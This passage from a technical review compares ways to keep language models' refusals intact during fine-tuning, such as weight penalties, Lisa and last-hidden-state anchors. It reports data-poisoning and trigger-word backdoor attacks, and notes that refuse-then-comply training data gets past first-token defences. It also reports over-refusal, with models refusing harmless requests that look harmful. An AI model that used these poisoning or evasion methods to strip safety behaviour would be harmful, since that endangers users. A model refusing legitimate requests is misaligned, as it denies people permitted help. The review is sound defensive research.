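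The proof also assumes that each phase reaches an exact minimum, whereas real phases consist of 100 or 900 noisy steps. It assumes that some subsequence of the weights converges, and its convergence rates require the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property (often abbreviated "KL", but unrelated to KL divergence), which limits how flat the loss can be near a stationary point. The paper doesn't estimate *L* for a model with billions of weights, so it is unclear whether ρ = 1 meets the condition. Even if it does, the theorem covers only the two training losses and gives no guarantee about other harmful prompts.

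### Lisa's results, in 2024 and since

The original experiments separate the two ingredients. All figures are percentages for Llama-2-7B after training on 5,000 SST-2 examples.

| Method | Harmful score, harmless data | Harmful score, 10% harmful data | Accuracy, harmless data | Accuracy, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 34.6 | 51.6 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Alternation only | 34.3 | 49.0 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
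| Penalty only | 31.4 | 32.3 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Lisa (both) | 34.9 | 40.2 | 95.1 | 94.8 |

In the stress test, the penalty alone kept the harmful score near the aligned model's 33.9% but lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Adding the alternation recovered the accuracy but lost about 40% of the safety gain. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 lowered Lisa's harmful score to 36.3% with accuracy still at 94.5%, so the default was probably too weak.

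We can learn little from the harmless data, because standard fine-tuning raised the harmful score by less than a point. The aligned model was also a poor reference to begin with, since the classifier flagged a third of its answers.

Lisa has since become a common baseline for newer defences. *Antibody* (2026), *Surgery* (2026), Lu and colleagues, and *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) all tested it on GSM8K. The first three report the same kind of harmful score as Huang and colleagues. *Unforgotten Safety* reports attack success averaged over three benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

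| Work and model | Harmful data | Harm: standard | Harm: Lisa | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody*, Llama-2-7B | none | 2.1 | 1.0 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| *Surgery*, Llama-3-8B | none | 15.1 | 11.3 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Alssum and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | none | 66.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| *Antibody*, Llama-2-7B | 20% | 23.9 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| *Surgery*, Llama-3-8B | 10% | 27.6 | 14.8 | 64.7 | 69.5 |
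| *Surgery*, Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 27.3 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 71.1 | 40.4 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Alssum and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 10% | 76.7 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 20.0 |

Lisa usually reduces harm but often lowers accuracy somewhat. Its results vary widely, and it made Gemma-2-9B worse. When the training data was poisoned, the methods from *Antibody*, *Surgery* and Lu and colleagues all led to fewer harmful answers than Lisa did.

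The drop from 66% to zero is the most striking result on harmless data, but it is hard to attribute to the penalty because Lisa also trains on safety examples throughout. Those examples may also cause excessive refusals. After training on the poisoned version of GSM8K, Lisa's model refused 18.0% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 1.3% after standard fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also objects that Lisa needs a lot of alignment data. That seems overstated, because Alssum and colleagues measured 3.1% attack success on poisoned GSM8K with 50 safety examples and 1.8% with 250.

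### Small distance, large change in behaviour

Lu and colleagues tested whether models with nearby weights behave similarly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B solely on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty (λ = 0.01) on the distance from the safe model's weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. An unpenalised run on 500 harmless film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, over twice as far as the run that removed the model's refusals.

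The weights at steps 60 and 600 were almost equally far from the safe model, at distances of 0.90 and 0.88, but they could have been up to 1.78 apart from each other. The penalty depends only on distance from the checkpoint, so it doesn't resist movement around the checkpoint at a constant distance.

Equal distances can have unequal effects if, as Springer and colleagues argue, refusals are sensitive to only a few weight directions. For a small change, the damage is roughly

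$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i\,d_i^2$$

where *d*_i is the movement along direction *i* and *s*_i the sensitivity. If *s* is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving 0.1 along the first does 0.5 of damage and moving 0.1 along the second does 0.00005. The proximal penalty is the same for both. A random change lies mostly along insensitive directions, which fits the harmless random changes that Nikkumbh and colleagues tried.

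EWC estimates each weight's sensitivity separately, and only before training. Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning shifts the sensitivity, concentrating it in the feed-forward blocks of the late layers, so the initial estimates may become outdated.

With LoRA, distance can also overstate how much the model has changed. LoRA adds the product of two matrices to the frozen weights. Doubling one matrix and halving the other changes neither the product nor the model, but a penalty on how far the two matrices move would be large.

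Blocking a few known harmful directions is also not enough when the training data are harmful. Lu and colleagues restricted the update to rank one, fixed one of its two vectors at random values and trained only the other. All eight attempts produced harmful scores above 65%, and their weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. Their defence leaves the weights free and holds the final hidden state on harmful prompts in place.

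### What this means for harmless data

When the data are harmful, complying with harmful requests lowers the task loss, so training pushes the model to comply through any weight changes the penalty still allows. With harmless data, the loss of refusals is only a side effect. The stress test therefore shows that staying close to the safe checkpoint doesn't guarantee safety, but the penalty could still help in benign fine-tuning. The test also used a single penalty strength, and a strong enough penalty would have stopped the model from learning anything, harmful or not.

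Fine-tuning on benign data can also move the weights in a harmful direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, measuring its movement along "danger" directions obtained by training on harmful examples. At first this movement grew quickly, from 0 to 6, while a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A penalty that kept the weights within the early range might have prevented most of the damage. But the same amount of movement did far more harm late in training than early on, so distance is a poor measure of how much safety remains.

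Alssum and colleagues provide the most direct test. They aligned Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on three harmless datasets and compared EWC with two other anchors. One trains the fine-tuned model to match the aligned model's last hidden states on the user's data, and the other trains it to match the aligned model's logits on stored safety examples. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the task score, both in percent.

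| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Hidden states, user's data | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Logits, safety examples | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

The weight penalty helped on all three datasets. On mathematics, however, it reduced attack success by only a third, and on code it cut the task score by more than half. No single penalty strength works well on all three, since mathematics needed a stronger penalty and code a weaker one. The logit anchor had lower attack success than the weight penalty on every dataset and a much better task score on code.

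### When a weight penalty is still worth using

The main advantage of a plain penalty is that it needs no safety data and no second model in the training loop. With LoRA and a fixed checkpoint, it can act on the size of the low-rank product that LoRA adds to the weights. Lisa has to store its moving checkpoint. In the original LoRA experiments, it took 8% more time and about 3 GB more memory than standard fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, *Surgery* reports that Lisa took more than twice the time and about 51 GB more memory.

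This makes a weight penalty reasonable for a team that trusts its data, has no safety prompts and lacks the compute for a reference pass. It can also stabilize training that alternates between datasets, as in Lisa. A team with even a few dozen harmful prompts paired with refusals will probably do better by matching the aligned model's outputs on them. A team that accepts data from strangers shouldn't rely on weight distance at all.

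Lower learning rates and shorter training also keep the weights close to their starting point, so a penalty should outperform both before it is adopted. In *Surgery*'s stress test on Llama-3-8B, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten brought standard fine-tuning down to Lisa's harmful score of 14.8%, but accuracy fell to 47.7%, compared with 69.5% for Lisa. Lisa used alignment data in that comparison, which a plain penalty would not have.

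## Keeping hidden states close to the aligned model's

A weight penalty is the same for two equally large changes, even if only one of them removes refusals. Comparing the fine-tuned and aligned models' hidden states on the same input measures something closer to behaviour, namely what each model computes. But a small shift in hidden states can still do more damage than a large shift in another direction. In stress tests, penalising the total drift of hidden states failed, while holding one carefully chosen state per prompt close to the aligned model's worked very well.

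### Layers, positions and scale

Let *h*_{ℓ,t}(*x*) be the hidden state after layer ℓ at token position *t* of an input *x*. The penalty adds up squared distances between the two models:

$$L_{\text{hidden}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h^{\theta}_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The sums can run over every layer and token or over only a few. If they cover a single position, it should be the one from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. In a chat model, the chat template (the fixed text that separates turns) usually adds a few tokens after the user's request to start the assistant's turn, and this position is the last of them.

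Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, so those layers can dominate the sum of squared distances. If a vector of length 10 and a vector of length 100 each shift by 10%, the shorter one adds 1 to the penalty and the longer one adds 100. Scaling all vectors to length one removes this imbalance. The squared distance is then 2 − 2 cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two models' vectors, so it can't exceed 4. But the penalty no longer measures changes in length.

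The code may also average the squared differences over the dimensions of a hidden state instead of summing them. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so averaging makes the penalty 4,096 times weaker at the same λ.

### Origin in image models

Earlier methods for reducing forgetting matched a network's outputs or last-layer features to the original network's. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to intermediate layers with a penalty called LDIFS, for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". The paper applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. LDIFS takes the hidden states of all 50 tokens at five points in CLIP's image encoder and scales each layer's states together, as one vector, to length one. It then penalizes their distance from the original encoder's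 states on the fine-tuning images, with a weight of λ = 10.

The researchers measured forgetting by training a linear classifier on the encoder's features for other datasets, before and after fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on satellite images without a penalty, accuracy on eight other datasets fell by 3.8 points on average. With a penalty on weight distance it fell by 0.9, and with LDIFS it rose by 1.3. All three versions classified at least 98% of the satellite images correctly. The hidden states also stayed close to the original model's on other kinds of images, even though the penalty covered only satellite images.

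Penalising only the last layer worked much less well. The other layers still drifted, and the encoder forgot more. LDIFS itself barely reduced emergent misalignment when Kaczér and colleagues applied it to language models.

### Why a small total distance can hide a lost refusal

The model prefers a refusal word to a compliant one by the difference between their logits. This lead equals

$$(w_{\text{refuse}} - w_{\text{comply}}) \cdot h$$

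where *h* is the last hidden state and each *w* is a token's row in the output matrix. Suppose the lead is 4 and the difference between the two rows has length 2. Moving *h* by 2 directly against that difference erases the lead and costs 4 in squared distance. Moving *h* by 20 at right angles to it leaves the lead unchanged and costs 400.

Averaging the penalty over all hidden states makes the problem worse. A 40-token prompt produces 1,280 hidden states in a 32-layer model, and the only one that feeds directly into the first response token gets a weight of 1/1,280.

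Benign fine-tuning moves hidden states substantially even when the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Cao and colleagues measured this movement relative to the distance between the aligned model's average states for harmful and for harmless requests. At the template's last token, the states moved by a median of 0.84 times that distance in models that kept refusing. Total movement was still somewhat related to whether refusals weakened. At the last token of the request, it was 0.54 times that distance in models with weakened refusals and 0.31 times in the others.

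The direction of movement at the template's last token was much more informative. There, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed in place. On a scale where the aligned model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, the harmful requests that weakened models still refused had a median of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for those they complied with.

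Values varied widely between individual requests. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, the value for a request for tools that scrape email addresses dropped from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied, while the value for a request about stealing personal information, which the model refused, stayed close to 1. These are correlations, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the compliance.

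### A stress test of total drift

Lu and colleagues tested a total-distance penalty on harmful data, alongside their test of weight distance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples and penalised the distance between its hidden states and the safe model's across all layers, with λ = 0.5. They measured drift as the straight-line distance averaged over layers. The harmful score is again the percentage of answers that were flagged, this time on 1,000 unseen harmful prompts.

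Between steps 120 and 480, drift stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12% to 59%. An unpenalised model trained on 500 harmless film reviews drifted further. As with weights, the model can change a lot while its distance from the reference stays constant.

Like the weight test, this one used a single penalty strength and only harmful data. The result is strong evidence against using total drift as a measure of safety, but weaker evidence that such a penalty would fail on harmless data.

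### Anchoring the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues conclude that an anchor should constrain the last hidden state. A network can arrive at a harmful answer by many internal routes, but it always computes the logits from this state. They call the state a geometric bottleneck and their method Safety Bottleneck Regularization. The method has two steps.

1. Before fine-tuning, the aligned model reads a few harmful prompts, and the code stores its last-layer hidden state at the final token of each. The default is eight prompts, which the researchers drew at random from a pool of 24 that includes "How to launder money successfully?"
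2. During fine-tuning, the model reads the same prompts at every training step, and the loss penalises departure from the stored states:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h^{\theta}(x_k) - h^{\text{ref}}(x_k)\big\|^2$$

*K* is the number of anchor prompts, and λ is 50 by default. The method needs no example refusals, and it no longer needs the aligned model once the code has stored the states. With eight prompts, training took 7% longer than without the anchor. The paper calls the penalty a mean squared error, but its formula sums over the dimensions, so anyone reusing λ = 50 should check whether the code averages or sums over them.

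### Results on poisoned data

The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 20 passes over four datasets, each with 10% harmful examples. The table gives the harmful score for each dataset and the average task score, all in percent. Among the competing defences, Vaccine trains the model to withstand simulated shifts in its hidden states, and Booster penalises updates in harmful directions.

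| Method | SST-2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average harmful score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 67.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| First-token constraint | 25.9 | 30.1 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 58.7 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| Vaccine | 61.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 59.8 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
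| Last-state anchor | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 78.2 |

The last-state anchor had by far the lowest harmful score on every dataset, and its average task score matched that of standard fine-tuning. The difference in safety is much too large to be noise. Its advantage in average task score over the first-token constraint is less certain. That advantage comes mostly from AlpacaEval, which had only 105 test prompts, and the first-token constraint scored higher on GSM8K (88.0% against 82.6%).

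The anchor also kept harmful scores low when Lu and colleagues changed the model and the share of harmful data. With 5% to 30% harmful examples mixed into SST-2, the average harmful score was 6.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.3% for Gemma-1.1-7B, compared with 68% to 70% after standard fine-tuning. The highest score with the anchor was 10.3%, for Gemma with 30% harmful data. Even a single anchor prompt reduced Llama's score to about 6%.

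The penalty strength did not need fine adjustment. On SST-2, a λ of 5 was too weak, while values from 10 to 100 kept the harmful score low with little loss of accuracy. The score was slightly higher at 100 (7.2%) than at 50 (5.8%), so differences of a point or two within this range probably mean little. At 200, the harmful score was 4.1%, but accuracy fell to 92.9%, from 94.6% with no anchor.

### Why the last layer did best

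In another experiment on SST-2, the researchers applied the penalty to one layer at a time. The harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty on layer 2 and 55.9% with it on layer 30. It dropped to 5.8% only when the penalty was on the last layer, layer 32.

Their explanation is that the layers after the penalised one can rebuild the harmful content. If so, two layers were enough to undo most of the protection at layer 30. Those layers could also use attention to draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens in the prompt, which the penalty did not constrain.

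Differences in penalty strength may account for part of the pattern. Hidden states vary in norm between layers, so a single λ doesn't constrain every layer equally, and a fair comparison would require tuning λ separately for each layer.

In LDIFS, by contrast, penalising the last layer alone did poorly, possibly because the penalty had a different purpose. It was meant to protect features for images unlike those used to compare the models, and constraining the intermediate layers too may help with that. Lu and colleagues tested the model on harmful requests that resembled the anchor prompts. They penalised one layer at a time, so their experiment doesn't show whether adding intermediate layers to the last one would help refusals carry over to less similar requests.

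### What a fixed hidden state guarantees

If the output matrix doesn't change, the last hidden state fully determines the next-token probabilities. A small departure from the stored state can change them only slightly, because the lead of one token over another can change by at most

$$\|w_a - w_b\|\,\|h^{\theta} - h^{\text{ref}}\|$$

In the earlier example, the two rows differed by a vector of length 2 and the refusal word led by 4. If the anchor keeps the state within 0.5 of its stored value, the lead stays at 3 or more, however the rest of the network changes.

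This guarantee has technical conditions. Many models normalise the last layer's output before multiplying it by the output matrix, and the logits are a linear function only of the normalised state. The output matrix must also stay fixed, as it does when LoRA is not applied to it. Full fine-tuning normally changes the matrix, so the same hidden state can give different logits.

Guo and colleagues took a model that had lost many of its refusals after full fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples. They replaced its last-layer state with the aligned model's at the position that predicts the first response token. This restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliance words. They present this as evidence that the final layer controls whether the model refuses or complies, but the result is nearly guaranteed because only the normalisation and the output matrix come after that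 state. Changes in those two probably explain the remaining 3%.

Keeping the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token close to the aligned model's is similar to applying a KL penalty to the first response token. When the distance between the states is zero, so is the KL divergence. When the state drifts, KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, whereas squared distance weights every direction equally.

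This similarity makes it hard to say why the method beats Qi and colleagues' first-token constraint. That constraint applies to the training examples, while Lu and colleagues compare the two models on eight harmful prompts that they chose in advance. They didn't test a first-token KL penalty on those prompts, so the advantage may come from the choice of prompts and not from the use of hidden states.

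### Beyond the first token

Lu and colleagues' guarantee covers only one token of the answer to each anchor prompt. In their summary of the paper for the ICML 2026 conference, they write more broadly that the anchor keeps the model safe "no matter how its internal settings are altered".

The model predicts the second response token from a different hidden state, at the position of the first response token. Every layer uses information from all earlier positions to compute that state, and the anchor constrains almost none of that information. Llama-3.1-8B usually opens a refusal with "I", so even an anchor that perfectly preserved the first token would allow both "I can't help with that" and "I can show you how".

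The low harmful scores must therefore come largely from the penalty's effect generalising to later tokens and other prompts. This is plausible because the penalty's gradient reaches weights in every layer, and the model also uses those weights to process other prompts and the rest of the answer. A model that has begun a refusal also tends to finish it.

To explain the generalisation between prompts, Lu and colleagues measured distances in the aligned model from one anchor prompt, a question about making a bomb. The mean squared distance was about 2.5 to 100 other harmful requests and 6.8 to 100 film-review prompts. They infer that harmful requests form a tight cluster, so anchoring one also anchors its neighbours. But the film-review prompts also differ from the anchor prompt in format, so harmless questions would have made a fairer comparison.

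Their backdoor experiment is more convincing. As in the backdoor attack by Qi and colleagues, the only harmful requests with harmful answers in the fine-tuning data were those containing a trigger, in this case the word "sudo". The harmful score on requests with the trigger was 65.7% after standard fine-tuning, 16.9% with the first-token constraint, and 4.7% with the last-state anchor. None of the anchor prompts contained the trigger, so the protection had to carry over to inputs unlike those the penalty covered.

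A safe opening is less certain to protect later tokens. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra safety training before full fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples weakened their refusals. Forcing answers to begin with "I'm sorry" cut attack success on HEx-PHI from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with about 10,000. How much a safe opening protects the rest of the answer therefore depends on the model's earlier safety training. Neither model was fine-tuned with an anchor, and an anchor's gradient might also have protected later tokens.

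Training data can be designed to exploit this gap. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that training on answers that first refuse and then comply gets past defences that act only on the first response tokens. Such answers would be a particular problem for the last-state anchor. They begin as the aligned model would, so the task loss doesn't conflict with the anchor on the first token, and the model can learn to comply later without moving the anchored state. Lu and colleagues didn't test this kind of data.

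A developer could extend the penalty to more positions by running both models on the same stored refusal and comparing their last-layer hidden states at each of its tokens. This would directly constrain how the model continues a refusal, but it would require longer anchor texts and still wouldn't constrain what the model does after a harmful opening.

### How far the results apply to harmless data

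Every training set used to test the last-state anchor contained at least 5% harmful examples. An anchor that withstands training on harmful answers should also limit the side effects of training on harmless data, but this is an inference. The experiments don't show how much of the damage from a dataset like Alpaca the anchor would prevent.

Cao and colleagues found that, in benign fine-tuning, the drift that accompanied lost refusals appeared at the template's last token and was strongest in the last third of the layers. This gives some reason to expect that a penalty on the last hidden state at that token would register the drift. A penalty at the last token of the request would be badly placed, because the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives there anyway.

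In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, matching last hidden states on the user's harmless data prevented most of the damage to refusals. This is direct evidence for anchoring the last layer, but not for the particular method of Lu and colleagues, because the penalty used no harmful prompts.

Over-refusal is the main untested risk. Cao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the aligned models at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. If those prompts lie close to real harmful requests, an anchor may hold them near refusal too. Lu and colleagues' task scores would not show this, because film reviews, news articles and mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests.

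The method takes little enough compute to be worth trying in benign fine-tuning, especially with LoRA, where the output matrix can stay fixed. The anchor should act on the position that predicts the first response token, and the method is worth comparing with a KL penalty on the same prompts.

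## Holding hidden states along safety directions and features

A penalty on the whole hidden state, such as LDIFS, resists all movement equally, including movement that the new task needs. Four recent methods instead penalize only movement related to refusal, using one direction per layer, a set of 32 directions, or 100 learned features. All four reduced the damage from harmless training data on at least some models. But none of the experiments compares the chosen directions with random ones, so part of the benefit may come from limiting drift in general.

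### Extracting a refusal direction

To extract a refusal direction, researchers record the aligned model's hidden state at the last token of each harmful and harmless request, subtract the harmless average from the harmful average, and scale the result to length one. They compute a separate direction for each layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 requests of each kind.

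Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with a harmful average of (4, 5) and a harmless average of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8). A state's position along this direction is its dot product with *r*. The harmful average is at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the harmless average is at 1.4.

A directional penalty squares the change in this position:

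$$L_{\text{dir}}(\theta) = \big(r \cdot (h^{\theta} - h^{\text{ref}})\big)^2$$

The table compares it with the penalty on the whole vector for two ways in which fine-tuning could move the harmful average.

| Movement | Position along *r* | Whole-vector penalty | Directional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.6) | 6.4 → 4.4 | 4 | 4 |
| (8, −6) | 6.4 → 6.4 | 100 | 0 |

The first movement takes the state towards the harmless side, and it adds the same amount to both penalties. The second is five times as long but at right angles to *r*, so it adds nothing to the directional penalty. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a directional penalty leaves 4,095 dimensions of each state free for the task.

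A difference between averages may not control refusal, so it has to be tested. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) estimated a candidate direction for each layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind. Among the directions that made the model refuse harmless requests when added, it chose the one whose removal left the fewest refusals of harmful requests.

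### ProCon: the direction drifts early

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction during benign fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B chat models with LoRA on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. At several checkpoints they re-extracted the direction and computed its cosine similarity with the original, where 1 means no change.

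The direction drifted in all three models, and most sharply in the first of ten passes over the data. In the LLaMA models the drift grew with depth. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers, though still strong in the deep ones. Du and colleagues suspected that this drift was one cause of the lost refusals, and built a penalty called ProCon (for "projection constraint") to test the idea:

$$L_{\text{ProCon}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big|\,r_\ell \cdot h^{\theta}_{\ell,t} - r_\ell \cdot h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}\,\big|\Big]$$

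The sums run over all layers ℓ and all tokens *t* of the training answers, and *r* stays fixed at its original value. Because the penalty uses the absolute change, it pulls as hard on a small drift as on a large one, whereas a squared penalty would pull only weakly while the drift is small.

The constant version used a penalty strength of 0.1 or 0.2. Strengths of 1 or 2 protected refusals better but reduced how much the model learned. Du and colleagues therefore also tried applying the strong penalty only at the start, for about four passes over the data with the LLaMA models and sixteen with Qwen2, followed by the usual ten passes with no penalty.

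Another variant adds 1,000 safety examples to the training data. Harmless instructions all lie on one side of the refusal direction, and the added examples extend the penalty to the other side. They also halved the length of the early phase the models needed.

### What ProCon achieved

The researchers tested each model on two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent, followed by the average harmful score from a GPT-4o judge on a scale of 1 to 5.

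| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 / 1.20 | 5.7 / 1.16 | 18.9 / 1.96 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 61.2 / 3.33 | 71.3 / 3.73 | 69.1 / 3.58 |
| Constant penalty | 28.8 / 2.06 | 62.7 / 3.16 | 36.3 / 2.42 |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5 / 1.39 | 37.9 / 2.36 | 33.5 / 2.16 |
| Safety data only | 35.3 / 2.51 | not reported | not reported |
| Constant penalty and safety data | 17.0 / 1.72 | 12.5 / 1.51 | 21.2 / 2.06 |
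| Early penalty and safety data | 12.9 / 1.44 | 9.2 / 1.36 | 17.6 / 1.74 |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one point of standard fine-tuning in every penalised run. However, the constant penalty gave LLaMA3 little protection, lowering attack success by less than 9 points.

The attack success rate comes from a keyword search for harmless phrases, which favours models trained on standard refusals. The judge's scores mostly agree with this rate, but not on whether the safety data help LLaMA2. Adding those data to the early penalty cut the attack success rate from 20.5% to 12.9%, while the judge's score rose slightly, from 1.39 to 1.44.

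For LLaMA3, the safety data made the largest difference, taking the early-penalty model from 37.9% to 9.2%. Without a run on safety data alone, we cannot tell how much the penalty contributed to the final result. The model also trains directly on the safety examples, so their benefit may come from that training rather than from a stronger penalty.

The early penalty alone restored LLaMA3's refusals of plain harmful requests but not its resistance to jailbreaks, a difference hidden by averages over both. With the penalty, its harmful score on plain requests from AdvBench was 1.13, almost the same as before fine-tuning (1.11). On AutoDAN, an automatic jailbreak, the score was 3.96, compared with 1.00 before fine-tuning and 4.61 after standard fine-tuning.

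The early penalty's benefit survived ten passes without any penalty. Du and colleagues attribute this to the high task loss at the start of training, which causes large updates and therefore sharp drift. The extra training doesn't explain the benefit, because standard fine-tuning for the same total time made the models less safe. Smaller updates at the start might explain part of it. Qi and colleagues found that raising the learning rate gradually prevented most of the damage on one dataset, and the ProCon experiments don't include a comparison with this method.

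In ProCon, penalising every layer worked better than penalising only the last. With the constant penalty on LLaMA2, attack success was 28.8% when all layers were penalised and 48.3% when only the last was. Lu and colleagues found the last layer best, but they anchored the whole hidden state on harmful prompts. Summing over all layers also makes the penalty much stronger at the same λ, so ProCon's comparison doesn't isolate the choice of layer.

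In a stress test with 100 harmful examples added to LLaMA2's training data, attack success was 67.1% with standard fine-tuning, 56.0% with the constant penalty and 39.8% with the early penalty. Safety data without a penalty lowered it to 46.4%, and safety data with the early penalty lowered it to 15.2%. When the researchers trained LLaMA2 on harmless GSM8K problems instead, the same combination reduced attack success from 51.4% to 9.5%.

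### The Safety-Direction Penalty for reasoning data

ProCon's direction separates harmful from harmless requests, a distinction that fine-tuned models usually still make. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction that separates refusing from complying. The researchers run the aligned model on each of 520 harmful requests twice, once followed by a refusal and once by the start of a compliant answer. The direction is the average difference between the two hidden states at the last token. The researchers acknowledge that it may not cover the variety of natural refusals, because all the refusals they used have the same wording.

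The penalty is the squared movement along this direction, averaged over a chosen set of layers *M*:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\big(s_\ell \cdot (h^{\theta}_\ell - h^{\text{ref}}_\ell)\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the safety direction and *h* is the hidden state at the last token of a training example. The method uses harmful requests only to extract *s*, and applies the penalty only to harmless reasoning data. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty still protected other inputs. In Qwen2.5-7B, average movement on harmful prompts in the penalised layers went from −7.08 to 0.05, where a negative value means movement towards compliance. They argue that the protection carries over because LoRA adds the same weight change for all inputs, but that doesn't follow, since one weight change can leave some hidden states alone and move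 others a long way.

They choose the layers in four steps.

1. Fine-tune once without the penalty and measure how much each layer's hidden states change. The measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of states have the same arrangement, regardless of rotation or scale. For each layer, divide the change (1 − CKA) on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones.
2. Penalise the block of layers where this ratio peaks. Counting from zero, these were layers 20 to 26 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B and layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model.
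3. If training with the penalty doesn't restore safety, look for movement along the safety direction in the other layers.
4. If there is such movement, extend the block to neighbouring layers whose ratio is above 1.

Penalizing only the first block was enough for the 7B model. In the 3B model, the penalty stopped the movement inside the first block, but the later layers moved about as far as before (an average of −3.0, against −2.8 without a penalty). The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, fell only from 20.3% to 18.7%. Extending the block to layers 19 to 32 lowered it to 10.0%.

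Penalising more layers can make a model less safe. When Zhu and colleagues extended the 7B model's block to layer 23, beyond the point where the ratio falls below 1, harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 19.3%. The table gives the results, in percent, for the blocks they finally chose. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | 3B: before | Standard | Penalty | 7B: before | Standard | Penalty |
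|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Accuracy, SafetyBench | 69.1 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Accuracy, GPQA | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |

By these measures, the penalty fully restored safety, with a modest drop in performance on science questions. But success was measured on the same HEx-PHI prompts that helped choose the layers, which favours the method.

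The rate of harmful answers also varied unevenly with penalty strength. In the 3B model, it was 7.7% at λ = 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5 and 13.3% at 5. Nothing in the method predicts this pattern, and judging the same answers repeatedly changed the rate by at most 1.3 points, too little to explain it. The cause is probably variation between training runs, which would then be nearly as large as the effect under study.

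Many of the 3B model's refusals are also of poor quality. Of the 270 answers to harmful requests that counted as refusals, 181 were repetitive reasoning loops, and 56 of those contained some harmful content. If those 56 counted as harmful, the share of harmful answers would be about 29% instead of 10%. The researchers don't give the same breakdown for standard fine-tuning, so it is unclear how the two methods compare.

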